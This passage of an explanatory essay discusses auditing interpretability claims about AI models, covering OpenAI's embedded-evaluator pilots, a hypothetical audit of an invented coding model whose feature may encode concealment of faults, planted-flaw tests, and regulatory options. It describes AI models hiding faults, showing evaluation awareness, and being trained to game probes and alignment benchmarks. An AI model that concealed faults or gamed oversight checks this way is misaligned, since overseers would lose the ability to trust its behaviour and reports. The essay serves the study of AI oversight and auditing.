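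OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The table summarises the arrangements, drawing on OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

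| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, with computing power for its own tests | Two reports |
| METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its own assessment |
| Transluce | A handful of models, their written reasoning, selected alignment tests and past transcripts, partly with its own tools | One report, without results on internal-only models |
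| Goodfire | Model internals, with its own software | Findings as the work goes on |

Goodfire's researchers have the clearest mandate to run tools on activations, but OpenAI says their work is mainly for its own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this closely resembles contract work. Apollo Research and Transluce could perhaps examine activations too, because both can run their own tests, but their stated tasks focus on training records, written reasoning and behaviour. So a member of the public who wanted an independent opinion on what a feature means would have no obvious place to get one.

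In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the evaluators' scopes are very narrow. Only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

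Access to staff helps auditors check interpretability evidence, because an abandoned analysis may survive only in someone's notes or memory. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, they can disclose that it declined.

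The timing of tests also matters. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents that arose earlier in development.

### Auditing the coding model

Suppose an auditor has full access to the invented coding model and must check the developer's claim that the feature represents role-play. The auditor's findings are also invented.

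The auditor first asks for the candidate list and everything the tool returned, including results that the developer left out of its report. A developer may have good reasons to discard results, but doing so can also skew the ones that remain. In the GPT-2 experiment, the discard rule that Mahale set in advance removed 0.3% of specifications under one metric and 78% under another. As a result, more than half of the remaining results came from a metric that should have supplied a quarter of them.

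In the coding example, the auditor finds that the developer ran 14 specifications and reported ten. Two of the missing four had crashed. The other two had returned concealment, and an analyst had dropped them as noisy, with no written rule for what counted as noise. Restoring those two gives seven results for role-play, two for evaluation awareness and three for concealment. The modal share falls from 0.70 to 0.58, and the flip rate rises from 0.51 to 41/66, or 0.62.

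Next, the auditor lists the specifications it considers defensible and reruns the analysis with a random sample of them. Refuting a claim of broad agreement this way takes much less work than confirming one. If 30% of defensible specifications disagree with the developer, nine random reruns will include at least one disagreement 96% of the time, because $1 - 0.7^9 \approx 0.96$. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of specifications agree, the auditor would need 59 reruns with no disagreements. In this example, three of nine reruns disagree, so the auditor stops.

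An auditor who can't run interpretability tools on a model's activations could choose the settings and watch the developer run the tools. Reviewing the developer's method is a weaker substitute, because reviewers who only read about an experiment are unlikely to find runs that the developer didn't report. OpenAI used such a review in 2025 for its open-weight model gpt-oss, since few outside groups could have repeated the large-scale fine-tuning involved. It kept a useful record of which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

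The auditor then tests the tool on planted flaws. It makes twelve copies of the coding model, trains six to hide faults, and gives the other six harmless extra training so that signs of fine-tuning alone don't reveal the flawed models. It gives all twelve to the developer's team without saying which are which. The team reports concealment in four of the six flawed models and one of the six harmless ones.

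This test of twelve models is too small to show that the tool works, though it may well work. Picking five of the models at random would include at least four of the flawed ones 12% of the time, and the true detection rate could be as low as 27% at 95% confidence.

The auditor also has to establish when the developer made its choices. Mahale provides a good model. Before the main run, Mahale committed a timestamped plan to a public repository and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. Mahale also recorded every departure from the plan in a separate file that allowed new entries but no changes to old ones, noting whether each departure came before or after seeing the result it affected. A developer that wants to keep its plan confidential could leave a dated copy with the auditor.

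The coding model's records show that the developer fixed the coverage level and the candidate list before running the tool. But the developer waited until after the steering test to enter the loss of 100 for fully releasing a model that conceals things. The auditor therefore checks whether a different loss would have changed the choice. If the probability of concealment is 18%, restricted release has the lower expected loss as long as the entered loss is above about 61. At the developer's estimate of 2%, the entered loss would have to be above 350. The late entry is bad practice, but the choice depends much more on the probability of concealment than on the exact loss.

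Finally, the auditor gives a verdict on each claim separately, because an outsider can accept a developer's conclusion and still dispute a step in the argument for it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models in question posed low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

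A claim is supported if an independent analyst would reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. It is inconclusive if a suitable method left more than one answer open, in which case more evidence might settle it. It is unsupported if the evidence contradicts it or if the developer's method could not have established it whatever the result. The developer should withdraw or rewrite an unsupported claim.

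| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The feature represents role-play | Inconclusive | Only 7 of 12 specifications agree, and only four known concealment features are available for testing the alternative |
| The explanation set has 95% coverage for features like this one | Unsupported | The calibration features were easier to label than features that testing flags |
| A restricted release will cause a loss of no more than 30 | Supported, with a higher chance of failure | The argument covers all three labels, and the auditor's own trial of code review gave results close to the developer's |

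The second verdict affects the third. Because the auditor rejected the 95% coverage, they use a more cautious limit on the chance of failure, 19% instead of 9%. The board can then decide whether 19% is acceptable.

The audit report should also list what the auditor asked for and did not get. Transluce has committed to publishing such a list for its work at OpenAI. It will also send its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Sending them to the board is a sensible compromise, because the people responsible for overseeing the company can see the evidence even when the public can't.

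### What a regulator could require

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. No one has settled on methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and companies don't usually make standardised claims that an auditor could check. A regulator that acts now has to write rules for evidence whose quality is hard to certify.

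A regulator could prescribe a method, but Mahale's results suggest that it could easily standardise the wrong thing. Requiring every developer to use the same tool and settings would let regulators compare models and prevent developers from searching for the settings that gave the most reassuring result. But standardising the ablation method would have reduced the flip rate only from 73% to 70%, even though the size of the GPT-2 circuits depended mainly on that method and how it interacted with the altered prompts. If a regulator fixed every setting, analysts would agree even when the prescribed method was wrong. The method would also go out of date quickly.

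Prescribing a method also gives developers a reason to train models to pass it. A company that has to pass a particular probe, for example, has a reason to train its model until the probe stops flagging a behaviour, whether or not the behaviour changes. Cotra notes that it is already hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. Developers could game explanation scores too. Mahale cites work by Hsia and colleagues showing that two common scores can rise without any change in the model's predictions or explanations.

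A regulator can reduce this problem by prescribing a level of performance instead of a tool. For example, it could require developers to find, with any tool they like, a given share of planted flaws in models that an outside body prepares and keeps secret. The outside body would have to keep inventing new flaws, and good performance on planted flaws might still not carry over to natural ones.

The regulator could instead require developers to disclose how uncertain their explanations are. The coding model's developer would have to report its explanation set, its flip rate, its discarded runs and the number of known concealment cases. The regulator wouldn't have to decide which method was right, and the rule would still apply as the technology changed.

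One difficulty is the compute required. Mahale considers the measurement light on compute, but the experiment used GPT-2 small, and Lan and colleagues expect exhaustive testing of frontier models to be prohibitive. Random sampling would help, because the number of reruns needed depends on the precision the regulator wants, not on how many specifications exist.

Disclosure rules can also encourage vague claims. In Mahale's experiment, 73% of specifications produced the most common statement for affected people when two statements were possible, but 48% did when eight were possible. A developer could therefore raise its score by making less specific claims. For the coding model, "The feature is active during unusual edits" would probably get full agreement, but it would be useless to the board. The regulator should require claims detailed enough to distinguish between explanations that call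 for different actions.

Disclosure's biggest weakness is that it doesn't oblige anyone to act. A developer could report that the probability of concealment might be 18% and still release the model in full. Public disclosure would also be limited if companies could redact as much as Anthropic did in METR's assessment, so the regulator would need its own right to see the unredacted version.

A third approach is to set a default for inconclusive evidence, such as a restricted release until the developer resolves the doubt or a review date arrives. This works even while the science is immature, and it gives the developer a reason to improve its evidence. The main objection is that it could restrict nearly every model, because many features, most of them unrelated to safety, have several possible explanations that current tools can't rule out. The default should therefore apply only when a safety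 case relies on the disputed explanation, or when one of the remaining explanations would be dangerous enough to change the decision.

Developers could respond to a default by describing doubtful evidence as conclusive, though an independent verdict would make this harder. A default would also strengthen their incentive not to look inside their models, so the regulator would have to pair it with a requirement to look.

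For now, the most workable rule is probably for regulators to require error rates and discarded results for any explanation that a safety case depends on, and to restrict the release if an independent auditor finds that explanation inconclusive. Regulators could wait to prescribe methods until tools perform well on flaws that the tools' developers did not plant. Under this rule, the coding model's developer could still begin a restricted release, but would need many more confirmed cases of concealment before using the role-play label to justify a full one.
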